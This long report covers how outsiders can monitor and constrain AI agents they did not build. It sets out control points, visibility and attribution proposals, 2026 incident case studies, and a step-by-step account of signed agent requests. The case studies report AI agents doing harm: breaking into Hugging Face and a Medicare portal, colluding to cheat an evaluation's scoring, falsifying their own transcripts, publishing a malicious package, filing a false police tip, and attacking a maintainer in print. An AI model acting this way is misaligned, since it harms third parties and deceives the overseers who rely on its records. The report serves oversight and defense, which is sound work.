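# How outsiders can monitor and constrain AI agents they did not build

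## What a publisher controls and what an outsider controls

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, accounts or a browser. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and waits for the next message, an agent takes a goal, such as buying a pair of walking boots for under £100, and then searches, compares, logs in, fills the basket and pays, often with nobody watching the individual steps. Since early 2025, Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others have built agents into their browsers and apps (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, *Designing Loyalty*, 2026), and several open-source agents are also available.

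Much of what an agent does happens on systems that belong to somebody else. The shop that takes the order, the bank that clears the payment, and the stranger who gets a message the agent sent to the wrong address did not build the agent or start it. A shop can refuse a sale and a bank can decline a card, but these outsiders have less information than the company that made the agent and fewer ways to stop it. How much less they can see and do depends on what the agent consists of and whose machines each piece runs on.

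### Who is who in one purchase

Amazon's "Buy for Me", introduced in April 2025, is a clear example. When a shopper in the Amazon app wants something Amazon does not sell, the agent buys it on another shop's website. That shop receives an order from software that a competitor built and runs. In May 2026 Amazon made the feature part of a larger assistant, Alexa for Shopping.

Suppose a shopper sends an agent to a boot retailer's site. The publisher is the company or group that built and released the agent or the model inside it. The model vendor, often the publisher, is the company whose servers run the model. The operator starts the agent and holds the account it runs under, while the user is the person it acts for. A shopper who starts an agent from her own account is both operator and user. If she instead uses an assistant that a price-comparison firm runs for its customers, the firm is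 the operator and she is only the user. The platform is the site or online service on which the agent acts, here the retailer's website. An outsider is anyone the agent reaches or affects who neither published nor operates it. The retailer is an outsider, and so is another customer who misses the last pair in her size because the agent bought it first.

The literature uses other names for these roles, and the names don't correspond exactly. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes a model developer, a system deployer and a user. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers. In this literature, "deployer" can mean the vendor, the publisher or the operator, and one company can hold several roles at once.

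Shavit and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and she notices too late for a refund. The model developer could have made the model more reliable, and the deployer could have required approval before any purchase. The user could have done the purchasing herself, and the airline could have required a human's consent before selling the ticket. Because any of the four could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others, and Shavit and colleagues warn that the blame may land on a party that could not reasonably have prevented it. The airline is the outsider here. It would have had to set up its consent check beforehand, for all its customers, to guard against a mistake in software it had never seen.

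### The parts of an agent and who can switch them off

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the result. The model plans, and the software around it, which the report divides into a harness and a scaffold, does the rest. The harness turns the model's output into actions, feeds the results back to the model, and may include checkpoints where a person must give approval. The scaffold adds tools, memory and other services.

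Whoever runs the model sees the text that goes into it and the text that comes out, and can refuse the next call. That stops the loop, unless the operator has a second model ready. Whoever runs the surrounding software also sees the user's goal and every step and result, and can end the process. The boot retailer can't see or switch off either the model or the software.

Tools are the things the agent acts through, such as a browser, a mail service or a booking system. A tool's provider sees only the calls that reach its own service, and it can refuse them. In this scheme the retailer's website is also a tool, so a shop can become part of someone's agent without having agreed to it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a flight-booking site as its example of a tool.

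All of this software has to run on a machine. For agents in a rented data centre, *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes the usual division of roles. The cloud provider hosts the environment in which the agent runs, the model provider controls the model, tool providers offer their own interfaces, and the application's owner supplies the code and the sensitive data. The cloud provider can shut the machine down. It can also see that a customer is using a lot of computing power, but it is harder to tell whether that customer is running agents.

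Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens the agent uses to get into accounts. Because the retailer issued the login, it can end the session or close the account, and the user can change the password. But the retailer sees only a customer's account, and a token valid at one shop does not link the agent's activity there to its activity at other shops. Similarly, the card issuer can decline a charge, but it sees only the merchant and the amount, not the instruction that led to the charge.

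The last part, the network connection, is the most exposed to the retailer, who can read the address a request came from and block it. However, addresses change, and several customers may share one. Some publishers also make their agents harder to recognise. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025 and found six that explicitly present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser or connect from home or local addresses. Only seven of the 30 had stable, published details that a website could use to recognise them.

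So the retailer's controls act only where the agent meets the shop, by blocking a particular purchase under a particular login. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, Perez (2026) argues more generally that many actors hold control over agents, and that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. An agent whose account is closed at the boot retailer can try another shop.

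### Three ways of running the same agent

The parts stay the same from agent to agent, but the hands that hold them do not. Three arrangements cover most cases.

Some agents run in their publisher's cloud. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for example, uses a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, with a browser and a terminal that has limited network access, and it asks for the user's approval at steps such as checkout. OpenAI controls the model and the surrounding software and can see how people use the agent. Few publishers have this much control. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a typical publisher depends on a separate vendor. HubSpot, a business-software company, lets its customers build their own agents on OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot foresee every way its customers will use these agents, and the customers cannot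 inspect the model. Even the company with the most control over an agent has little control over the outside tools it uses, including retailers' sites.

In the second arrangement, the operator controls everything except the model. The operator's machines run the harness, tools and prompts, and call a vendor's model over the internet through an API (a connection for software). *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) calls this the default way to deploy a capable agent, because it spares the operator the cost of hosting and gives access to the strongest models, and reports that malicious operators choose it for the same reasons. The vendor logs each call against an account, as does a company such as OpenRouter or Fireworks AI when it serves an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download).

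The third case is a self-hosted agent, which runs an open-weight model on its operator's own machines, so no model vendor can see or stop it. An agent with open-source code is not necessarily self-hosted, because its model may still run on a vendor's servers. OpenAI and Google, for example, both publish the harness code of their command-line agents, Codex and Gemini CLI, but keep their leading models on their own servers.

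| | Agent in its publisher's cloud | Operator calls a vendor's model through an API | Self-hosted agent on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Sees the run; can pause a session, suspend an account or change the agent for everyone | Can change what it releases next; cannot reach into the operator's machines | Can change later releases; has no hold on copies already downloaded |
| Model vendor | Often the publisher itself; if separate, can cut off the publisher and so all its agents | Sees the model calls and the account; can warn, slow, suspend or terminate it | There is none |
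| Platform | Can refuse requests, cancel orders and close accounts on its own site; can complain to the publisher if it can tell who that is | Same levers on its own site; needs the right vendor's help to reach the operator | Same levers on its own site; no vendor to ask |
| Public authority | Can direct a known company, where the law gives it the power | Can use legal process to get the account holder's details from the vendor | Must find the operator some other way, or work through cloud companies, platforms and payment firms |

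In all three arrangements, the operator ought to be the one who can stop the agent most easily, but this is not always the case. Staufer and colleagues found documented pause or stop functions for 20 of their 30 agents, and none for four agents that act autonomously. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent at once.

The top right-hand cells of the table are nearly empty, which affects what governments can do. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and global access to Fable 5 returned only on 1 July. An authority can therefore affect a very large number of agents through one vendor, though in this case it could not do so selectively.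 The power it used was an export-control measure. Perez finds no US legal instrument written for AI that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. The same order would not have affected a model already on someone's own computer.

The platform's row hardly changes from left to right. A retailer can block a self-hosted agent as easily as a hosted one, if it can detect the agent. This makes platforms the most dependable point of control toward the right, but it also gives them considerable power over users who have done nothing wrong. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of the conflict between platforms and users' agents, treats the platform's control as a veto that is useful against security risks but tends to discourage users and agent companies from investing in anything the platform can later block.

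### The observability gap

Suppose the boot-buying agent malfunctions and starts placing and cancelling orders by the hundred. The retailer can see the orders, the accounts, the network addresses and the timing, but it can't tell from these which vendor's model is behind the orders, or which account with that vendor. The vendor's logs show that account and a long series of calls about boots, but those calls are a few among a vast number, and nothing marks them as the ones causing trouble. Chocron and colleagues use the term "observability gap" for this split between the outsider, who sees only an agent's actions, and the vendor, who sees only the model calls that produced them.

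The vendor learns something about the effects of an agent's actions, because the harness feeds results back to the model. But it learns only what the operator's software reports, and the operator can filter or rewrite the results before sending them.

This gap was visible in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without knowing where it came from, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity inside its own test. No one connected the attack with its source until the two investigations came together. OpenAI was the agents' publisher, vendor and operator, so all the internal records belonged to one company. That did not help Hugging Face, because nothing in the attack traffic pointed to OpenAI.

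Human attackers leave the same kind of split trail, as Chocron and colleagues acknowledge, and investigators can piece together a single incident from platform records, network logs and legal process. But they argue that agents can generate incidents faster than people can reconstruct them one at a time. To address this, they propose canaries, distinctive signals that someone places in content the agent will read and that the vendor then looks for in its logs.

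That requires the vendor to have logs. Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that vendors were already selling models to business customers with a promise not to log inputs or outputs, though Google's version still kept records for 72 hours. They also noted that a vendor may have good privacy reasons for not keeping logs. A vendor that has made this promise can't do much to help the retailer later.

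### Two proposals for working from the outside

Two papers with Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI as first author describe what outsiders would need. The 2024 paper assesses three measures to increase visibility, which it defines as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used.

An agent identifier shows that an agent is involved in an interaction, and possibly which one. It could be as simple as a header, a short line of text sent with a request to the boot retailer. Someone has to decide which of the agent's outputs carry the identifier, who may read it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent is present. The identifier can also link to an "agent card" with more detail, such as test results for the underlying system, this particular agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. If a regulator received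 complaints about an agent running financial scams, it could match the identifier in the transactions to the card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down. The retailer could use the same information to decide whether to serve the agent.

Real-time monitoring means automated checks while the agent is working. It does not require anyone to store what the agent did, just as a chat service can delete an abusive message without keeping a transcript. It catches only problems that a system can recognise immediately, such as a breached spending limit, a leak of sensitive data, or the use of a forbidden tool. A deployer could hold a suspicious purchase until the user confirms it, much as banks do. To detect some problems, such as many agents settling on the same high price, the monitor has to combine information about all the agents involved.

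Activity logs help people investigate harm after it happens. Chan and colleagues want both deployers and tool providers to keep them. The deployer's logs may better show how a tool affected the agent's overall behaviour, while the tool provider's logs may show more about the effects of the tool itself. For harms that build up slowly, such as those from a hiring agent with a hidden bias, they may have to keep the logs long after the agent has stopped running.

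All three measures rely mainly on the deployer, because it already sees the inputs and outputs. For agents that bypass deployers, the paper turns to two other parties. Cloud companies could ask customers with very large deployments to prove that they have such measures in place. But a handful of companies dominate cloud computing, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. Tool and service providers could refuse agents that carry no identifier, though the paper admits that an agent can skip the interface meant for software and use the website as a person would. If useful services accept only certified deployers' agents, users will also have to accept whatever terms those deployers offer. The paper suggests starting with voluntary standards and free tools for issuing identifiers. It also concedes that visibility is not enough, because people who can see how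 an agent is harming them may still have no power to intervene.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, extend the plan to cover intervention. Most safety research tries to change the agent itself, by training it to follow instructions or resist manipulation. They consider this useful but insufficient, for several reasons. Training one agent well does not determine how many agents from different makers will deal with each other and with everyone else. Nobody knows how to make a model fully resistant to deliberate attack, so a business that deals with agents will want further assurance. Such measures also help only where somebody adopts them, and a criminal operator has no reason to. They compare training agents to training drivers, and point out that traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras work on trained and untrained drivers alike.

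The 2024 paper had already given a related reason, which is that tests before release cannot account for what users and deployers do later, when they retrain a model, connect it to new tools or chain its calls together. *Regulating AI Agents* reaches the same view from a legal perspective, but adds that some protections, such as preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data, work better inside the model. Perez argues that where nobody can guarantee that an agent can be stopped from the inside, the law has to rely on permissions and external layers of control that do not need the agent's cooperation.

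"Agent infrastructure" is the paper's term for technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it interacts with the world. This infrastructure has three functions.

- Attribution connects actions and properties with particular agents, users or companies. It includes tying an agent to a legal person, as a number plate ties a car to its keeper, and certifying claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use. The legal identity need not be public; a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when someone has a claim.
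- Shaping interactions covers the meeting itself. The retailer could open a separate channel for agents and, if a malicious prompt began spreading among them, close it without turning away human customers. Oversight layers let a person or an automated system reject an action before it takes effect. Agents would also need common ways to communicate and to make commitments that hold.
- Detecting and remedying harm means channels for reporting incidents, and rollbacks, which void or undo what an agent has done.

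The road comparison makes the proposal look a little stronger than it is. A state issues number plates and can punish a driver without them, but Reid and colleagues describe an open internet where no central authority governs the agents that meet there, and trust is either "verified or absent". Certification has failed online before. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a firm that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. Attackers can also steal an identifier or use it to pick out valuable targets.

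The pieces also differ in how much they depend on adoption by others. Oversight layers and rollbacks are worth having even if few others adopt them. Identifiers are useful only if other parties recognise them, and by the end of 2025 Staufer and colleagues found just one agent in 30, ChatGPT Agent, that signed its web requests cryptographically so that a site could verify their origin. Separate channels also require agents to prefer them. Chan and colleagues thought agents might, because at the time agents still struggled with pages made for people and would do better with a simpler interface. They warned that this advantage might not last and that encouraging the use of such channels could therefore be urgent. At least one agent in the 2025 index, Browser Use, was already marketed as browsing "like a human".

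## What happened to outsiders whom agents reached in 2026

In 2026, some real organisations were in a similar position to the invented boot retailer. AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an Australian government agency and several companies. One agent sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a murder, and another published an attack on a volunteer programmer. In all but the programmer's case, the agents came from large AI companies, mostly during training or testing. Some of the outsiders waited nearly three months to hear what had happened, although one company held all the internal records and should have been able to tell them easily.

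### Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got into Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they took passwords and keys, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control over part of Hugging Face's computing infrastructure. In its own reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test they were trying to pass.

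Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. Its monitoring system uses a language model to separate real warnings from the daily noise, and several warnings together revealed the intrusion, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It might have detected the attack sooner. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT firm noze, says that several security tools picked up signs of the attack while it was under way, but none of the alerts got a high enough priority for anyone to connect them in time. The attack also ran over a weekend. Hugging Face cut the intruders' network access on 13 July, then fixed the flaws they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It reported the attack to the police and, on 16 July, announced it publicly.

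Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions to investigate, far too many to read by hand, so it turned to leading commercial models. They refused because the log was full of real attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Other victims are likely to meet the same problem. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would normally have taken days, but a small business may have neither the hardware nor the staff to do the same. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face was also lucky enough to recover some of their logs from the computer they had been working from, which belonged to somebody else.

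Even so, Hugging Face said in its statement of 16 July that it did not know which model was behind the attack, or even whether it was a vendor's hosted model or an open-weight one.

OpenAI did not know the source either. On 17 July, after reading about the break-in, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether any OpenAI data had been affected. Two days later a security alert went off inside OpenAI's research network, and at first nothing connected it with Hugging Face. While investigating the alert on 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. In its own investigation it had also found the name of an OpenAI server, a clue to the source, although its public statement had named nobody. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents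 were probably responsible, and informed the public the next day.

Hugging Face learned who was behind the break-in nine days after it began. OpenAI had been getting warnings for much longer. In May its agents had created material on Hugging Face using credentials that the site's users had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this to the July attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged odd behaviour in OpenAI's research network. The staff on call traced it to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

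Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. If OpenAI had caught and reported the May activity, Hugging Face would have known six weeks before the break-in that agents were trying leaked credentials on its site.

Much of this account comes from OpenAI, and the outside check on it was narrow. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and that about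 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers, but the three researchers concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked so they could cheat it. The researchers had access to the agents' written reasoning, which Hugging Face did not.

They also found that about 7% of the agent transcripts they assessed were false in places, because the agents had worked out how to make one command appear in the record as another. They saw only small-scale falsification. Still, an outsider who asks a vendor for an agent's transcript would be wise to compare it with records the agent could not alter.

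The researchers were not asked to examine OpenAI's response or most of what happened before the attack. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. The question that matters most to other outsiders is when OpenAI could have known and whom it should have warned, and for that they have mainly OpenAI's word.

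Besides attacking Hugging Face, the agents stored stolen material in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". They also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing firm, was running, and launched much of the attack from there. They were using both the account and the application by 9 July, before they got into Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised.

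### Australia's Medicare statistics portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records for similar incidents and found one that was weeks old. An internal agent had been researching public spending on medicine. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian eastern time on 19 June, it got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

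The agent saw unpublished aggregate statistics and parts of the portal's internal files, and it left a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, and the portal does not hold individual private data, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

The Australian government later tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the affair. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws a timeline from them that shows how the time was spent.

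- OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- It then took another 29 days to write to Services Australia. Its email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, at an address the agency keeps for security tip-offs from the public.
- The agency's staff noticed the email at 2.12 p.m. the next day, when they made their daily check of the inbox. They began checking the fault on 14 September, after the weekend, and confirmed it on the 15th.
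- The prime minister's office and the country's cyber security coordinator heard nine days after the email was sent.

Press reports often date the breach to 18 June, the US date. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, gives a figure of 84 days, which is the count from that US date to 10 September in Australia. Using one time zone for both dates gives 83 days.

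The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, publicly rebuked OpenAI on 24 September for the delay and for using a public mailbox. The mailbox complaint seems the weaker of the two, because the agency had set up that address to receive reports of this kind, and a stranger who had found the fault would have used it too. But OpenAI's own agent had been inside the server, and an unexplained email to a general inbox was a poor way to make sure the right people knew.

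OpenAI said it had spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, largely abandoned that defence when he apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and promised immediate notice in future, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The case for early notice is strong here because the fault was still there when Services Australia checked in September. Anyone else who found it could have used it for almost three months, including a final month when OpenAI knew about the incident but the agency did not.

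The 54-day delay before that is harder to fix with a promise, because OpenAI could not report what it had not found. It went looking only after the Hugging Face attack was discovered. If Hugging Face had not spotted its own intruders, Services Australia might have waited much longer.

### Companies breached by Claude and Gemini

Anthropic also reviewed its records, and on 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet. In TechRadar's reading, Anthropic mainly blamed failures in the tests' software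 and operation.

An agent that has been told its targets are fictional has less reason to hold back. These breaches are therefore weaker evidence that agents are willing to break rules than the attack on Hugging Face, where many agents recognised that what they were doing was outside their task. The distinction makes little practical difference to the three organisations, because agents broke into their systems either way.

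During Anthropic's test, one of the models, Mythos 5, put a malicious package on PyPI, a public library from which programmers download Python code. The package ran on 15 systems, including one that belonged to a security vendor. The owners had installed it from a library in everyday use, and nobody had targeted them specifically. Such a victim would have no obvious reason to suspect an AI company, and would be even less likely to know which one to ask.

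Anthropic discovered the three breaches when it reviewed its transcripts. If any of them happened in April, about three months or more passed before the public disclosure, though the organisations may have heard earlier.

There is less evidence about Google. According to the TechRadar article, Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. The article does not name the companies or say how the breaches came to light. "Confirm" could mean that Google told the victims or only that it admitted the incident publicly, so the four months can't be assumed to measure the same thing as the Medicare figure.

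The same author counts about 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. His own tally, which draws on lab reports and other documented cases, comes to more than 80. These counts depend heavily on companies searching their records and publishing what they find, and they miss incidents that neither the company nor the victim noticed.

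### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

An agent can also affect an outsider without breaking into anything. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a Philadelphia police web form for tips about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, and invited the police to get in touch. The model was in an automated test in which it made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out.

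*Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, an ABC News report carried by The Pulse of NH, quotes Anthropic as saying that its instructions to the model ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms. This was a large omission for a test on random live websites, because a form usually goes to a person, who may act on it.

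The police website flagged the message as spam, and it never reached an investigator. Officials did not explain why the site flagged it. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the following day, according to the police statement reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

TechRadar reported that the tip went undetected for 72 days. Anthropic did take that long to find it, but the department's own defences had dealt with the message long before, without anyone knowing that an AI agent had written it. Anthropic took another nine days to report the tip, so the police waited 81 days in total. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable, although OpenAI took longer to report the Medicare case after finding it, at 29 days.

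Anthropic said that this and the other incidents it had identified had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for the tip, but that was because a spam flag stopped it. If the message had got through, detectives could have spent time on an invented sighting and might have questioned someone who lived on that street. After 81 days, the damage would also have been harder to undo, because other decisions could by then have been based on the tip.

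### An agent with no laboratory behind it

In February 2026, months before any of these cases became public, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer who helps decide what code goes into the library, rejected the change because the project wanted each contribution to have a human behind it who understood the code. The agent then looked into his past work and published an article with his name in the title, accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position.

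Shambaugh told the story in a blog post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). He learned of the agent's article about him without a company's help, because the agent linked to it in the discussion of the rejected code. But he had no one to complain to. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, and its public profile didn't identify its owner. Shambaugh could reject the code and publish a reply, but he couldn't switch the agent off and didn't know who could.

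The operator later came forward without giving a name, and said that they had not told the agent to write the article or read it before it went out. They had set the agent up as a kind of experiment in contributing to scientific software, and had left it running for several days after the article appeared. They had also switched between models from several vendors, so no single vendor had a full picture of what the agent was doing. A complaint to one of them might have turned up only a fragment. (Linking an agent's actions to the account responsible, known as agent attribution, is difficult enough when there is only one vendor.)

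Outsiders cannot easily check the operator's claim to have had no part in the article. A person who wanted to attack a maintainer and blame the software would say the same thing. Whether the claim is true matters for deciding who was at fault, but it made little immediate difference to Shambaugh, because the article was public and named him either way.

This was also a smaller harm than a break-in at a company or government agency, and the victim was unusually well placed to respond because he understood the technology and could publish an answer that many people read. Someone with neither advantage might have learned of the article only when an employer asked about it.

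### How far the test cases apply to released agents

OpenAI ran the Hugging Face agents without several of the safeguards it puts on its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. Most of the damage came from an internal model that was trained to be very persistent and never meant for release. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public systems would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. That may well be right, but OpenAI is judging its own product. Either way, the attack is weak evidence of how often an ordinary shopping agent will break into a retailer.

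The other cases are harder to dismiss. Anthropic had already released Claude Haiku 4.5, which was doing fairly ordinary things on web pages. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the Hugging Face attack, is also commercially available, although the agents in the test ran with fewer safeguards than the public version. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the breaches there were "not super sophisticated", which suggests that similar breaches may not require an exceptional model. Shambaugh's attacker was an ordinary deployment that a private individual started for private reasons.

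The disclosed incidents don't show how often such incidents happen. A few dozen is very few compared with billions of runs, but nobody has published how many incidents the companies' searches would miss. Released agents also spend less of their time on hacking exercises than agents under test do, and more of it working in real accounts with real money.

It is also unclear whether outsiders would hear sooner about a released agent. Products often have live monitoring that these tests lacked, so the vendor might notice within minutes. But the records of a released agent are often split between vendor and operator, and even with all the records in one place, OpenAI took 54 days and Anthropic 72 to find a single incident. An outsider's own logs may not last much longer, since companies typically keep them for 90 days, according to a TechRadar article.

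The waits in the table run from the agent's first known contact in each incident to the first notice from the company responsible, unless the entry says otherwise.

| Outsider | Who noticed | Who contained it | Who traced it | Wait to be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face's own monitoring | Hugging Face, which cut the agents' access on 13 July | OpenAI, with evidence from Hugging Face, on 20 July | 9 days |
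| Services Australia | OpenAI, by 12 August, in a review of past runs | Services Australia began repairs in mid-September, long after the agent's visit | OpenAI | 83 days (84 if US and Australian dates are mixed) |
| Three organisations breached by Claude | Anthropic, in a review of test transcripts | Unclear | Anthropic | Unclear; public disclosure on 30 July, for tests dating back to April |
| Philadelphia police | The police website flagged the tip as spam; Anthropic found it on 28 September | The police website; Anthropic later ended the test | Anthropic | 81 days |
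| Three companies breached by Gemini | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | About four months until Google confirmed it, on the word of one opinion article |
| Scott Shambaugh | Shambaugh, from the agent's own link | Nobody outside could stop the agent | Nobody; the operator came forward unnamed | No notice; he saw the article himself |

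## Checking an agent's declared identity

During the July attack, nothing in the traffic that reached Hugging Face pointed to OpenAI. The publisher of an ordinary agent can have it declare its identity in every request. If the boot retailer knows which company's agent placed an order, it can apply its rules for that company and contact that company when something goes wrong. But anyone can declare a false name, so the retailer needs a way to check the declared identity.

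### User-agent strings and published addresses

The simplest declaration is the user-agent string, a short line of text in a web request that names the software sending it. A publisher can put its agent's name there, but the retailer can't verify it because the sender can write anything. A thief can copy the string of a well-known shopping agent, and an agent can send the string of an ordinary browser such as Chrome.

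An agent sometimes has an innocent reason to identify itself as Chrome. Meunier and Major (2026) note in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent may run on Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built, and may have to present itself as Chromium for pages to display properly. The line of text that identifies the agent then also has to make pages display properly.

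Publishers can also list the IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) from which their agents connect. These are harder to fake than a line of text, but many agents run on rented cloud machines. The cloud company and the agent's publisher both list these machines' addresses, but neither list gives much evidence of which business is renting a machine. If the publisher gives up a machine, the next customer may get its address, and a retailer with an old list will keep trusting it. A publisher can buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive and the block may have a bad reputation from earlier use. A list also doesn't help with an agent on the shopper's laptop, which connects from her home address.

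The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, discussed the problem at a meeting in July 2025. The minutes (IETF, 2025) mention another existing method, looking up which domain name belongs to an IP address, and note that it has operational problems. An agent's publisher and a site could also agree on a secret password beforehand, but this is impractical for an agent that might visit any shop on the web.

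### One signed request, step by step

In February 2024, the IETF published HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a general method for attaching a cryptographic signature to a web request. Its Web Bot Auth working group is adapting the method for bots, including search crawlers and shopping agents. Meunier, of the web-infrastructure company Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, wrote the group's main draft.

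The group adopted that draft as a working-group document on 1 September 2026, and it expires in March 2027 unless someone updates it. According to *web-bot-auth*, a guide on a personal blog, the group was supposed to submit finished specifications for approval by 30 April 2026, so the group is late.

Signing requires a pair of keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign. Anyone with the matching public key can check those signatures but can't make new ones. Suppose the shopper's agent wants to open the retailer's page for walking boots.

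1. Before any of this, the agent's publisher puts its public key in a file at a standard location on its own website. The web address of that file becomes the agent's identifier.
2. The agent adds three headers to its request. One gives the publisher's web address. Another lists what the signature covers, when the agent made it, when it expires and which key to use. The last contains the signature itself. It must cover the publisher's address and at least the retailer's domain name.
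3. The retailer, or a company that handles its web traffic, fetches the key file from the publisher's address. It picks out the right key and checks that the signature matches the request and is still in date. It can keep a copy of the file so that it doesn't have to fetch it every time.
4. If the signature passes, the retailer applies its own rules for that publisher, such as a limit on requests per minute. If the signature doesn't match or has expired, it is invalid. If the retailer can't get the key, the request is only "unverified", and Meunier and Major advise against treating it as either genuine or forged, because the publisher's server may simply be down.

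The retailer has to record which address each key came from. Otherwise a dishonest agent could sign with its own key but give a well-known publisher's address. The retailer would recognise the key from an earlier visit, accept the signature and blame the publisher for whatever the agent did next. The publisher would have no way to notice, because nobody would have fetched its file.

Copied signatures are another weakness. If a signature covers only the retailer's domain name and the publisher's address, anyone who obtains it can attach it to any other request to the same retailer until it expires. A signature from a request to look at boots would also work on a request to order them, although the thief would still need access to the shopper's account. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, which still gives a thief a long time to use one. The agent can prevent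 most of this reuse by also signing the type of request, the exact page and a digest of the contents, but the draft makes none of these compulsory. Patton (2025), who works at Cloudflare, told the IETF's HTTP group that he and a colleague feared the method might not be secure enough for this use, and they proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it.

A stolen key is worse, since a thief can use it to make new signatures. The draft contains no way to revoke a key. The publisher can delete the key from the file, but each site will keep accepting it until its stored copy of the file expires. In the draft's example of a key file, that takes up to a day.

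### What a valid signature proves

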